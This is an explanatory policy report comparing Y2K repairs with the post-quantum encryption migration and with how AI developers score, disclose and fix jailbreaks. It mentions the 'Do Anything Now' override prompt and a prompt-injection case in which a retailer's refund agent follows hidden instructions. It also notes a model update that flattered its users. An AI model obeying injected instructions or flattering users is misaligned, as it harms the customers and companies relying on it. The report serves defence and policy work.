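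Suppose a hospital begins its migration at the start of 2027. Its patient records must stay secret for ten years (X = 10), the migration will take seven (Y = 7), and a quantum computer able to break its encryption will arrive in twelve (Z = 12). X + Y is 17, five more than Z. The hospital finishes at the start of 2034. A record that it sends just before then must stay secret until 2044, but an attacker who copied it can read it from 2039, five years too soon.

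A record that the hospital sends in January 2027 is not at risk, because it needs protection only until January 2037, two years before the machine arrives. Records sent from 2029 until the migration ends are at risk. In this example, the hospital therefore has two years (Z − X) to protect its patient records, although it has given itself seven.

The hospital does not have to convert everything in those two years. Appointment reminders may need to stay secret for only a year, so it could leave them on the old encryption for up to eleven years. Applying the rule to each entry in its inventory gives the hospital an order of work, with the longest-lived secrets first. For Y2K, GAO instead recommended a ranking based on how badly a failure would hurt an agency's work. A little-used archive that would have come near the bottom of a Y2K list could come near the top of the hospital's.

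Digital signatures usually allow more time. For most of them X is effectively zero, because attackers need the machine to forge a signature, so the hospital only needs to finish within twelve years. Equipment that nobody can update is an exception. If a heart monitor checks its software updates against a key in a read-only chip, the monitor's working life replaces X. A monitor that goes into service in 2033 and lasts ten years would accept forged updates from 2039 onward.

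The rule's weakness is that nobody knows Z. If the machine arrives in nine years rather than twelve, Z − X is −1, so an attacker may already hold records that will be readable too soon, and no migration could be fast enough to protect them. If it takes twenty years, the hospital's seven-year plan leaves time to spare. Expert estimates vary at least that widely. A careful organisation plans for an early arrival, because finishing too soon wastes some money and causes some inconvenience, while finishing too late exposes the records permanently.

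### The dates for encryption

Governments have set deadlines based on this reasoning, though they differ on how cautious to be. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in 2026, gives US federal agencies until 2030 to change key establishment on their most important systems and until 2031 to change signatures. Key establishment comes first because recorded traffic is already at risk.

NIST proposed its own schedule in the November 2024 draft of IR 8547. It would deprecate RSA with 2,048-bit keys, and other methods of similar strength, after 2030. An organisation may keep using a deprecated method but has to accept the risk. After 2035, NIST would disallow all public-key methods that a quantum computer could break.

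In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published three target dates for the move to post-quantum encryption, and EU member states set out a common roadmap that June. Otto reports that Google has set a 2029 deadline for its own systems.

| Who set the date | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
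| Executive Order 14409, for the most important federal systems | New key establishment, then new signatures | 2030, then 2031 |
| NIST, draft IR 8547 | Deprecate RSA-2048 and similar; disallow all vulnerable methods | After 2030; after 2035 |
| Britain | Find affected systems and plan; move the highest priorities; finish | 2028; 2031; 2035 |
| European Union | Start; protect high-risk uses; protect medium-risk uses | End of 2026; end of 2030; end of 2035 |
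| Google, for itself | Finish | 2029 |

The NSA's purchasing rule has the earliest effect because equipment an agency buys in 2027 may rely on the same cryptography for many years. The rule also presses vendors to supply the new methods, which they must do to sell to the military.

Meeting a deadline does not guarantee safety under Mosca's rule. If a federal agency had the hospital's ten-year secrets and finished its key establishment at the end of 2030, Y would be 4. X + Y would then be 14, still more than the Z of 12, and the agency's traffic from 2029 and 2030 would become readable while it still needed to be secret. The agency would have to convert the systems that carry those secrets well before the official date.

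### Why the dates moved in 2026

Until 2026, US policy aimed at 2035. The executive order moved the main federal deadline up to 2030, and Google's date is 2029. The estimated size of the machine an attacker needs had been falling quickly. A smaller machine could arrive sooner, so planners had to assume a smaller Z. They could respond only by reducing Y, because they could not shorten how long a medical record or a state secret has to stay private.

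The December warning came after these changes, so it can't have caused them. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster. It repeated its call for inventories and told them to move their web services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that the recent advances, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, posed a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

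Two separate pieces of news were behind that week's alarm. Anthropic's results cast some doubt on the replacement methods, which might lead an organisation to wait for something better. The discoveries that the agencies mentioned without details concerned methods already in use, which is a reason to hurry. The agencies favoured speed. That seems right on the public evidence, since Shor's algorithm is a known way to break the old methods completely and nobody has a practical attack on the new ones. But an organisation that hurries to install ML-KEM should make sure it can replace that too.

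The episode also shows that planners should not estimate Z only by watching quantum hardware improve, as most of them had. Hardware improves over years and partly in public, but a mathematical discovery can shorten Z suddenly, and an attacker who makes one has a strong reason to keep it secret.

In *NCSC advises urgent action on migration to post-quantum cryptography*, Britain's NCSC supported the warning and asked organisations to act urgently, but in line with its existing timelines. Otto reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted those with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up, but advised a "measured approach" for most users. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing certificates and so gains from urgency, made the fair point that some operators of critical infrastructure may not have the money or staff to move as quickly as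 the threat requires.

### Do official deadlines change behaviour?

The evidence on whether deadlines speed up repairs is mixed. No government has set a deadline for some agencies and not for similar ones, so there has been no clean test. The Y2K figures show rapid progress after OMB began to check, but agencies would have worked faster anyway as 1 January 2000 approached.

The FAA missed its own inventory deadline while nobody was in charge. Its repairs sped up after a central office with real authority took over, although the calendar deadline had not changed. Social Security began work in 1989 without any government deadline. Both cases suggest that an official date matters less than whether someone in the organisation is responsible for the problem.

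The federal encryption inventories point the same way, because an annual legal duty has still not produced complete lists.

The fastest progress on post-quantum encryption so far came without an official deadline. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum key establishment. Browser makers had switched it on in their products, and most users never noticed. Very few websites had adopted post-quantum certificates, a change that requires many more organisations to act. A deadline therefore seems likely to matter most where no small group of vendors can make the change for everybody. The NSA's purchasing rule will be a useful test of this, since a vendor that ignores it loses sales.

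### Hours and weeks

AI developers work to a much shorter schedule. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days. The US order that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 took effect immediately. Anthropic restored the model with its new classifier on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

OMB's method of setting a final date and counting back through several milestones suits the preparation for a repair of this length, but not the repair itself. A deployer can give itself until the end of a quarter to list its agents, record how to cancel their credentials and choose a replacement for each model. Like the assessment phase of Y2K, these tasks are slow but have a clear end, and they determine how much a company can do in the first hours of an incident.

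Somebody has to decide how urgently a fault needs repair. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government had no common way to judge this, and they disagreed about the jailbreak that Amazon had found in Fable 5. When Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, it proposed that the industry agree on a scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

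### Scoring a jailbreak

The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A technique that speeds up even experts scores high.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. One that works on the first prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
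- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already online scores high.

A technique for bypassing a model's safeguards is more serious when it works on many kinds of questions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. A technique that works for only one question gives an attacker much less, and the developer can often block it with a narrow patch.

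A fuller draft followed within days, and Mitchell (2026) reported on it on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The draft introduced the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (information only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

To find the level, an assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. Assessors may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the developer has no quick way to block the technique or an attacker could combine it with another unfixed weakness. The ban on lowering the level makes it harder for a developer to argue a bad score down afterwards, but the developer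 can still choose low scores at the start.

A jailbreak's capability gain score depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw just then, when no other tool could, the score would have been high. If a jailbreak led a model to do the same thing today, the score would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

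The same rule would settle the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. Weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit. On those results the capability gain is zero or close to it, and a gain of zero would make the finding CJS-0. The rule is reasonable because blocking Fable 5 does little good if an attacker can use another model. But Anthropic is in a dispute with its government and has written a scale that favours its own position, which is a reason to have someone else apply it.

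A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability and gets the full score once it is public. The severity can therefore jump on the day someone publishes, and a developer that postponed the repair because the score was low would then have to hurry. The low score also assumes that nobody else has found the technique, which a developer can rarely know.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who report flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of AI companies whose models the technique affects counts for 25 per cent of the score, the share of models for 15 per cent, and flexibility across subjects and the danger of the resulting output for 30 per cent each. A jailbreak with full marks for flexibility and danger that works on one company out of five, and two models out of ten, scores 10 × (0.25 × 0.2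 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.8. If it worked on all of them, it would score 10. The formula has no term for what an attacker could already do with other tools, so 0DIN and Anthropic could rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite orders.

By November 2026 the industry still had only proposals for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed its own rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are similar to three of the four in Anthropic's proposal.

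### From a score to a date

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical. An analyst works it out from factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether they need an account, and how much data they could read or alter. The base score does not change with time, so Log4Shell still scores 10, as it did in 2021, although most organisations patched it long ago.

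CVSS scores don't come with deadlines either, so CISA had to set them. In 2019 it ordered federal agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity flaws within 30. That left agencies with long lists of severe flaws, many of which attackers never used. So in November 2021 CISA started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and gave each a deadline, usually two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies were fixing the flaws in the catalogue faster than other flaws. Some of that speed probably came from the news that attackers were using them, rather than from the deadlines.

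Anthropic has promised a response only to the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it has announced a team to watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day. The proposal sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak scored medium or high, and the response to a critical one begins only when the developer itself confirms the severity. CISA's catalogue is stricter on both points, since an outside body decides what goes on the list and publishes the deadline.

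A developer could borrow more from CISA by setting two deadlines for each severity level, one for a temporary measure and a later one for a lasting repair. For a critical jailbreak, it might have to block the affected requests within hours, even if that meant refusing many harmless ones, and then have weeks to train a more precise classifier. Both deadlines would have to be counted from when the report arrives, because a developer could otherwise delay the repair by disputing the severity.

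That depends on someone submitting a report. Fable 5's reporting programme accepts submissions from anyone without a confidentiality agreement, but it pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* adds that most AI companies leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. The CJS scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks. It would not have rated the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which involved no attacker or hacking, yet OpenAI had to act on it within days.

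A deployer also needs its own ranking, because a developer's score describes the model and not what a particular company has connected to it. CVSS allows for this by letting each organisation recalculate the score for its own circumstances. Suppose the furniture retailer uses one model to write product descriptions, to answer customers and issue refunds, and to help its programmers, with access to the live website. The developer announces a medium-severity jailbreak that makes the model follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. The description tool can wait, because a member of staff reads each description before it appears. The refund agent reads messages from strangers all day and can pay out £100 at a time, so the retailer should cancel its payment credential first. The programmers' agent reads fewer messages from outsiders but could do far more damage, so the retailer should remove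 its access to the live website the same day. The retailer can make all three decisions before the developer has a fix if its inventory lists each agent's tools and credentials.

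## Getting vendors and rivals to share what they know

The furniture retailer can cancel its agent's payment credential in time only if somebody tells it about the fault. The people who know often work for another company and may have commercial reasons to say nothing. Y2K managers had the same problem, because most organisations depended on software and equipment that others had made. In 1998 the US Congress passed a law to encourage companies to share what they knew.

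### Why companies kept quiet about Y2K

A hospital that wanted to know whether its infusion pumps would work in 2000 had to ask the manufacturer, and often got no useful answer. *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act Enacted*, a note from the law firm Thelen Reid, describes businesses as long frustrated by how hard it was to get such information from vendors.

GAO takes its explanation from the final report of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Companies feared that customers would sue them over anything they said about a product's readiness or their tests, so it was safer for a manufacturer to say nothing than to write "we believe this pump is fine." Companies also worried about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so two electricity companies might hesitate to compare test results for the same meter. Finally, a firm that had paid to find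 a fault in a common component had little reason to share the result with a competitor.

Companies also kept quiet because they worried about how investors would react. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to shareholders, and its staff had told them this included Y2K. But according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the companies' disclosures in March 1998 contained disappointingly little. Some left out Y2K altogether, on the premise that it didn't materially threaten their business. In off-the-record conversations, Senate staff got the impression that many corporations would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall. After a Senate hearing in June 1998, the SEC published a formal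 release explaining what companies had to disclose about Y2K.

### What the 1998 act protected

The White House sent Congress a proposal on 27 July 1998, and President Clinton signed the resulting law on 19 October, according to Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*. The law, the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), gave legal protection to two overlapping kinds of communication.

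A "year 2000 statement" was almost anything a company said about whether a system could handle the new dates, including plans, estimates and test results. If the statement was wrong, a person suing over it had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it was material and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless. That is a higher standard of proof than an ordinary civil case requires. A company could also pass on somebody else's statement if it warned readers that it had not verified the statement, so a trade association could circulate its members' test results.

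A "year 2000 readiness disclosure" was a written statement that a company had labelled as one. With a few exceptions, such as fraud, a customer could not use it in court to prove that its contents were true. If a vendor disclosed that version 3 of its payroll program would fail in January 2000, a customer who sued could not use the disclosure to prove that the program was faulty. The customer could still run the program with the date set to 2000 and show the court what happened.

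Congress also suspended antitrust law for companies that cooperated solely to prevent or correct date failures, or to share information for that purpose. The exemption ended in July 2001 and never covered boycotts, dividing up a market, or fixing prices or output. A federal agency could also make a special request for data, but it had to keep the answers confidential, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

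The act left regulators' powers intact, and shareholders could still sue over statements in a company's SEC filings. It generally did not change contracts or warranties. A company that advertised a product to consumers as ready for 2000 could not use the act as a defense if they sued over that claim. The act also did not require anyone to share information, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000*.

### What companies then shared

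After the act passed, several large telephone companies said they were willing to share Y2K information with smaller ones that contacted them. Electric power industry leaders began holding regional conferences for local distributors, where they discussed faults they had found, particularly in embedded chips, and how to test for them. By the end, nearly every business with a website linked to a statement about its readiness. Companies and countries that started late could learn from those that had already done the work.

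The act probably helped, but it's hard to say how much. The President's Council credited it with increasing openness, but the Council's chair had helped submit the proposal to Congress. The head of the Information Technology Association of America, whose members gained legal protection, also praised it. Some sharing also began earlier. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs had a website on the readiness of medical equipment by April 1998, six months before the act. It received about 317,000 inquiries by September 1999. Manufacturers could answer a question there once instead of replying to every hospital.

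The President's Council also set up more than 25 working groups, one for each part of the economy. Federal agencies led them, and over 250 outside organisations took part. The groups collected information on readiness and planned for failures that could affect a whole industry. The Department of Energy worked through the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, and reported that this helped it monitor progress while dealing with the companies' concerns about privacy and competition. During the date change, eleven private organisations reported on the condition of sectors such as electricity and telecommunications.

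Direct warnings did not get every system fixed. The agency that ran Medicare contacted about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers directly. After the date change, its contractors still received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, from only 872 submitters. The agency traced most of these to providers that had not upgraded their systems, which the government did not control.

### How a new encryption method reaches a buyer

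Secrecy is less of a problem in the move to post-quantum encryption. NIST published its standards, and anyone can read the code of the main encryption libraries. The move is slow because many organisations have to act one after another.

A firewall with post-quantum key establishment depends on work by several organizations. NIST first had to publish ML-KEM, which it did in August 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules for internet connections, had to work out how two computers should use it when they connect. Programmers then had to add it to a library such as OpenSSL, which included it in version 3.5, released in April 2025. The firewall maker has to build that library into its product and test it before a customer can buy and install it.

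Federal agencies must wait longer, because they may use only encryption that has passed tests against a government standard, FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the part of the product that does the encryption, called the cryptographic module, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. This process has often taken more than a year. Suppose a vendor has its firewall ready in April 2026, the laboratory takes six months and the review takes fourteen. A private hospital could buy the firewall immediately, but a federal agency would have to wait until December 2027, more than three years after NIST published the post-quantum standard.

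Certification can also delay repairs, because a certificate covers particular versions of a module. If the vendor fixes a bug, the corrected version may not be certified until the reviewers accept the change. The agency then has to choose between a certified module with a known fault and a corrected one without a certificate. Deployers of AI face a similar choice when they have tested one version of a model and the developer offers a safer one that they have not tested.

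Even without certification, vendors may wait for orders while buyers wait for products. A purchasing rule like the NSA's can end the waiting, and rules for contractors extend the effect. Companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information for the US Defense Department must already protect its confidentiality with certified modules and require the same of subcontractors who handle it. So when NIST stops approving an old method, the change reaches small suppliers that have never sold anything to the government. But a purchasing rule can't shorten the certification queue. If no certified product exists, the buyer has to ask for an exemption, and a vendor that expects its customers to get exemptions has less reason to hurry.

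### Who learns of an AI flaw

An AI developer can change a model that runs on its own computers without any of these steps. When other companies stand between the developer and the user, each sees a different part of the system and may be the first to notice a fault.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change | How they usually hear of a fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests and its direct customers' requests | The model and its safety classifier | Researchers, customers, the cloud host |
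| Cloud host | Errors and traffic on its own machines | The software that runs the model, and its settings | The developer, security researchers |
| Deployer | Conversations in its own product | Instructions, tools and credentials | Notices from suppliers, complaints from users |
| User | Their own conversation | Whether to go on using the product | The deployer or the news |

Any party may be the first to learn of a flaw. Amazon, which sells access to Claude, found the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to the June suspension, so the cloud host learned of the flaw before the developer did. A user may be the first to notice something odd, such as a refund the retailer never meant to offer, but cannot tell whether the model, the instructions or the payments system caused it.

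### The GLM-5.3 leak

Cloudflare runs AI models for its customers through a service called Workers AI, including GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, a fault in the software between GLM-5.3 and its users meant that the service could include text from one customer's request in its answer to another (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, 2026). Cloudflare found 155 such answers.

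Before a model writes an answer, it processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. Cloudflare used one group of processors for this stage and another to write the answer, and copied the cache from the first group to the second. The software wrote each new request's data over the old data without erasing the memory first, which is common practice because it is faster.

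Cloudflare had set GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, but the cache on the first group of processors had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before the launch but assumed that SGLang, the open-source program it used to run the model, would reject prompts too long for the cache with an error. SGLang accepted them. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports that this configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang and exposed cache memory across requests. The model could therefore read data left in the cache by another customer's request and use it in an answer.

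All 155 answers came from prompts longer than 681,280 tokens, or roughly half a million English words, so most customers would never have triggered the fault. Cloudflare's tests had relied on status codes, which report whether a request succeeded. These could not reveal the leak because the service produced no error message (Baba Aissa, *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, 2026).

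Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, found the leak and reported it on 8 September through Cloudflare's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Cloudflare fixed it the next day and published its explanation on 26 October, 47 days after the fix. On 9 September its status page showed "increased errors" with GLM-5.3 for about six hours, according to the copy in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026). It is unclear whether that notice was about the leak, but readers could not have learned from it that a stranger might have seen their text.

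Retraining GLM-5.3 would not have fixed this, and Z.ai could not see it happening on Cloudflare's machines. Other operators running SGLang with the same division of work most needed the warning, whatever model they used. Cornelißen advises them to update. The retailer's inventory entry should therefore name the serving software and its version as well as the model, if its suppliers will disclose them.

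Delaying publication can be reasonable, since it gives other operators time to update before attackers read the details. Customers whose text has leaked need to know much sooner, because they may have to change a password or warn their own clients. A company can tell them privately on the day it finds out, without explaining how the flaw works.

### Where to report a flaw

Evron could use the bug bounty because the leak was an ordinary security flaw. A researcher who finds unsafe behaviour in a model has fewer options, because most disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks. If the same technique works on five companies' models, the researcher may have to report it five times. Someone who finds a software flaw can instead report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts all the affected vendors. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks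 that worked on chatbots from several companies, so it can do this for AI too, but AI developers don't have to take part.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It opened in mid-July as Gold Eagle. AI models now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and Gold Eagle is supposed to check the reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws matter most and help distribute the patches. Companies choose whether to take part. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

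A month after the launch, security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted the clearinghouse could handle the volume of reports (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC already used. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said CERT/CC did not have enough analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expected researchers to keep reporting most flaws to the vendor first. Chainguard runs its own coordination project, so it has some interest in the outcome. But Moussouris and Lorenc both thought a clearinghouse could help tell people about a flaw and what to do about it, much as the medical equipment site did for hospitals.

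The bigger problem for unsafe AI behaviour is that Gold Eagle covers only software vulnerabilities. The bug in SGLang would qualify, but the GPT-4o update that flattered users would not, and a jailbreak would qualify only if officials chose to treat it as a software vulnerability. No comparable clearinghouse tells deployers which versions of which models have known behavioural faults.

Companies are also unsure what would happen to the information they submit, the same worry Y2K vendors had in 1998. At the end of July the government had not explained what confidentiality rules applied, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that reported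 flaws voluntarily.

The most likely protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It limits companies' liability when they share information about cyber threats and defences, and adds antitrust and confidentiality protection, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). GAO reported that in 2000 Congress was already considering a cybersecurity bill modelled in many respects on the 1998 Y2K act.

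But the 2015 act is close to expiring. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that a stopgap kept its protections in place only until 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul wants any long-term version to include a provision on speech. A company's lawyers will find it hard to recommend a long-term reporting scheme when its legal protections could soon lapse. By contrast, the antitrust exemption that Congress gave companies in 1998 lasted until a year and a half after the date change.

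### Talking to rivals

AI developers already exchange some safety information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants more legal certainty and has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

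On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

The lawsuit is about the pace of development, and antitrust law is much harsher on competitors who agree to limit what they sell than on those who exchange technical information about a fault. Congress made a similar distinction in its 1998 exemption. If a new law copied that exemption, one developer could safely send another the details of a jailbreak. Two developers who agreed to delay their next models by six months would get no protection, because they would be limiting output. A harder case is an agreement to keep two existing models offline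 until both companies have a classifier that stops a shared jailbreak. They would be correcting a fault, but customers would have fewer models to choose from in the meantime. Congress told the courts to read the 1998 exemption narrowly, so the companies could not count on being protected.

*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from its publisher, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators issued similar guidance in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Guidance does not require Congress to act, and regulators can still pursue a cartel that calls itself a safety group. But it does not bind private plaintiffs, such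 as the subscribers in the September case, and only Congress could give developers firm protection from that kind of claim. Those subscribers are not suing over an exchange of technical information, so their case is weak evidence that developers need such protection to share jailbreaks.

### Would a law like the 1998 act fit AI?

If Congress passed the 1998 act again with "AI safety" in place of "year 2000", a developer could write to its customers that one version of its model gives in too easily to insistent users, and a customer who lost money could not use the letter to prove that this was true. The developer would have less to fear from writing, and the furniture retailer might hear about the fault earlier.

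Protected statements would be harder to define for AI than for Y2K, because Y2K statements concerned one kind of fault and "AI safety" could include almost anything a developer says about its product. The 1998 act protected a false statement unless the company had been dishonest or reckless. Under an AI version, a developer could make optimistic claims about a model it had hardly tested, and a retailer that sued over them would have to prove recklessness. The exception for consumer advertising would not help, since the retailer is a business.

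The rule on evidence would also hurt victims of AI faults more than it hurt victims of Y2K faults. A customer could prove that a payroll program was faulty by running it, but a customer whose text leaked from Workers AI cannot recreate Cloudflare's system as it was on 1 September, so Cloudflare's own account may be the best evidence available. AI companies also often disclose a fault after it has hurt someone, whereas Y2K disclosures mostly came before any harm, when keeping them out of court hurt few people.

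Companies could put everything about their Y2K fixes on a website because the fixes were useless to criminals. Publishing a jailbreak is riskier, since it may work on every model whose developer has not yet blocked it. The confidential data requests in the 1998 act suit this kind of information better, although the government would then hold the sort of collection that Moussouris warned about.

Legal protection would also leave the commercial reasons for silence in place. If corporations in 1998 were willing to pay a fine to protect their share price, protection from lawsuits was unlikely to make them disclose what they knew. Luta Security instead suggests that governments consider liability laws for commercial software vendors, which would make it more expensive to leave a known flaw unrepaired. Governments can also make reporting compulsory. A California law signed in September 2025 requires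 large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. But the law is meant for extreme events, so developers would not have to report a model that flatters its users.

A narrower law could avoid most of these problems. It would protect technical reports that a company sends in confidence to a coordinator, or to others who run the same model or software, but not the company's public claims about safety. Victims could still obtain the company's records and use them in court, and the company would have to tell affected customers promptly. Choosing an end date would be harder than in 1998, when Congress knew the problem would be over by 2001. For AI, Congress would have to pick a date and renew the law later, and renewal can go wrong, as in the dispute over the 2015 act.

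## Building fixes that work beside unfixed systems

A company has to repair its systems while its customers, suppliers and other departments go on using unrepaired ones. In 1997 GAO told federal agencies to expect repaired and unrepaired systems to be in use together, because some vendors' corrected products might not arrive until late 1998 or early 1999, and some outside suppliers of data might not finish their repairs until 1999. Every repaired system therefore needed a way to exchange information with unrepaired ones. Systems that have moved to post-quantum encryption and AI models that have been fixed need this too, but the unrepaired systems cause different problems in each case.

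### Widening the year and guessing the century

The thorough way to repair a Y2K fault was to widen the date field, so that a file stored 1996 instead of 96. This was harder than it sounds because old business files often kept each record as a row of characters in fixed positions. If a record starts with a six-digit date (year, month, day) followed by a four-digit payment, widening the date to eight digits moves the payment two places to the right.

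A payment of $250 on 1 January 2001 is then stored as 200101010250. An unrepaired program reads the first six characters, 200101, as 1 January 1920 and the next four, 0102, as a payment of $102. Both values look valid, so nothing stops the program. With 31 December 1996, it would find a month numbered 96 and probably stop with an error, which is better than continuing with wrong values. Anyone who widened a file therefore had to simultaneously change every program that read it, or put a converter between the file and the unrepaired programs.

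GAO called these converters bridges. A bridge from a repaired system to an unrepaired one drops the first two digits of the year. A bridge in the other direction has to guess the century to add them. GAO also asked agencies for filters to catch data that did not meet the new standard. It warned that converting a large database took so long that an agency might have to do the work at another site. It also warned that some agencies might have to run the old and converted systems side by side.

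The alternative, called windowing, left two digits in the file and changed how each program interpreted them. A programmer chose a pivot, say 30. The program then put 20 in front of any year below 30 and 19 in front of any other year, so 25 meant 2025 and 75 meant 1975. With this change, the program for the savings account in the background section reads the opening year 95 as 1995 and the current year 00 as 2000, and correctly pays $250 of interest for five years. Because the file stayed the same, programmers could repair one program at a time while the unrepaired ones kept using it.

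A window covers only a hundred years, in this case 1930 to 2029. A pension system with customers born in 1925 cannot use it for birth dates, because it would put their births in 2025. Programs that share data also need the same pivot. If one uses 30 and another uses 50, the first reads a bond's maturity year of "40" as 1940 and the second reads it as 2040. Some programmers let the pivot move forward each year, but then the meaning of an old record can change. If the pivot is always 31 years ahead, "31" means 1931 when the program runs in 2000 but 2031 when it runs in 2001.

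A fixed window also works for only a limited time. With a pivot of 30, a program misreads the current year from 2030, but a program that calculates the end of a ten-year loan fails from 2020. Teams that chose 20 as the pivot had only until 2020 before their programs misread the current year. Programmers kept making similar choices after the Y2K repair. Splunk, a company founded in 2003 whose software collects and searches computer logs, warned customers in late 2019 that older versions would stop recognising two-digit years on 1 January 2020 because their date patterns stopped at 19. New York's parking meters stopped taking cards that same day, although the maker blamed an expired security setting, which is a related mistake but not windowing.

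Windowing was still a sensible choice for a system that its owner would soon replace. The danger was assuming that the replacement would happen, as programmers had in the 1970s. An inventory of each pivot and the year it would fail would have dealt with most of the risk.

### Bad dates from doctors' offices

When submitters had not repaired their systems, Medicare contractors received claims dated 1900 or 2099 and sent them back. By mid-February 2000, 45 contractors had received at least 50,475 such claims from 872 submitters, according to GAO.

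This was a fairly good way to fail. No genuine claim made in 2000 was for treatment in 1900, so the repaired computers could recognise the error from the date alone and reject the claim before the error spread. The extra work fell mainly on the providers that had not upgraded, since they had to correct the claim before they were paid.

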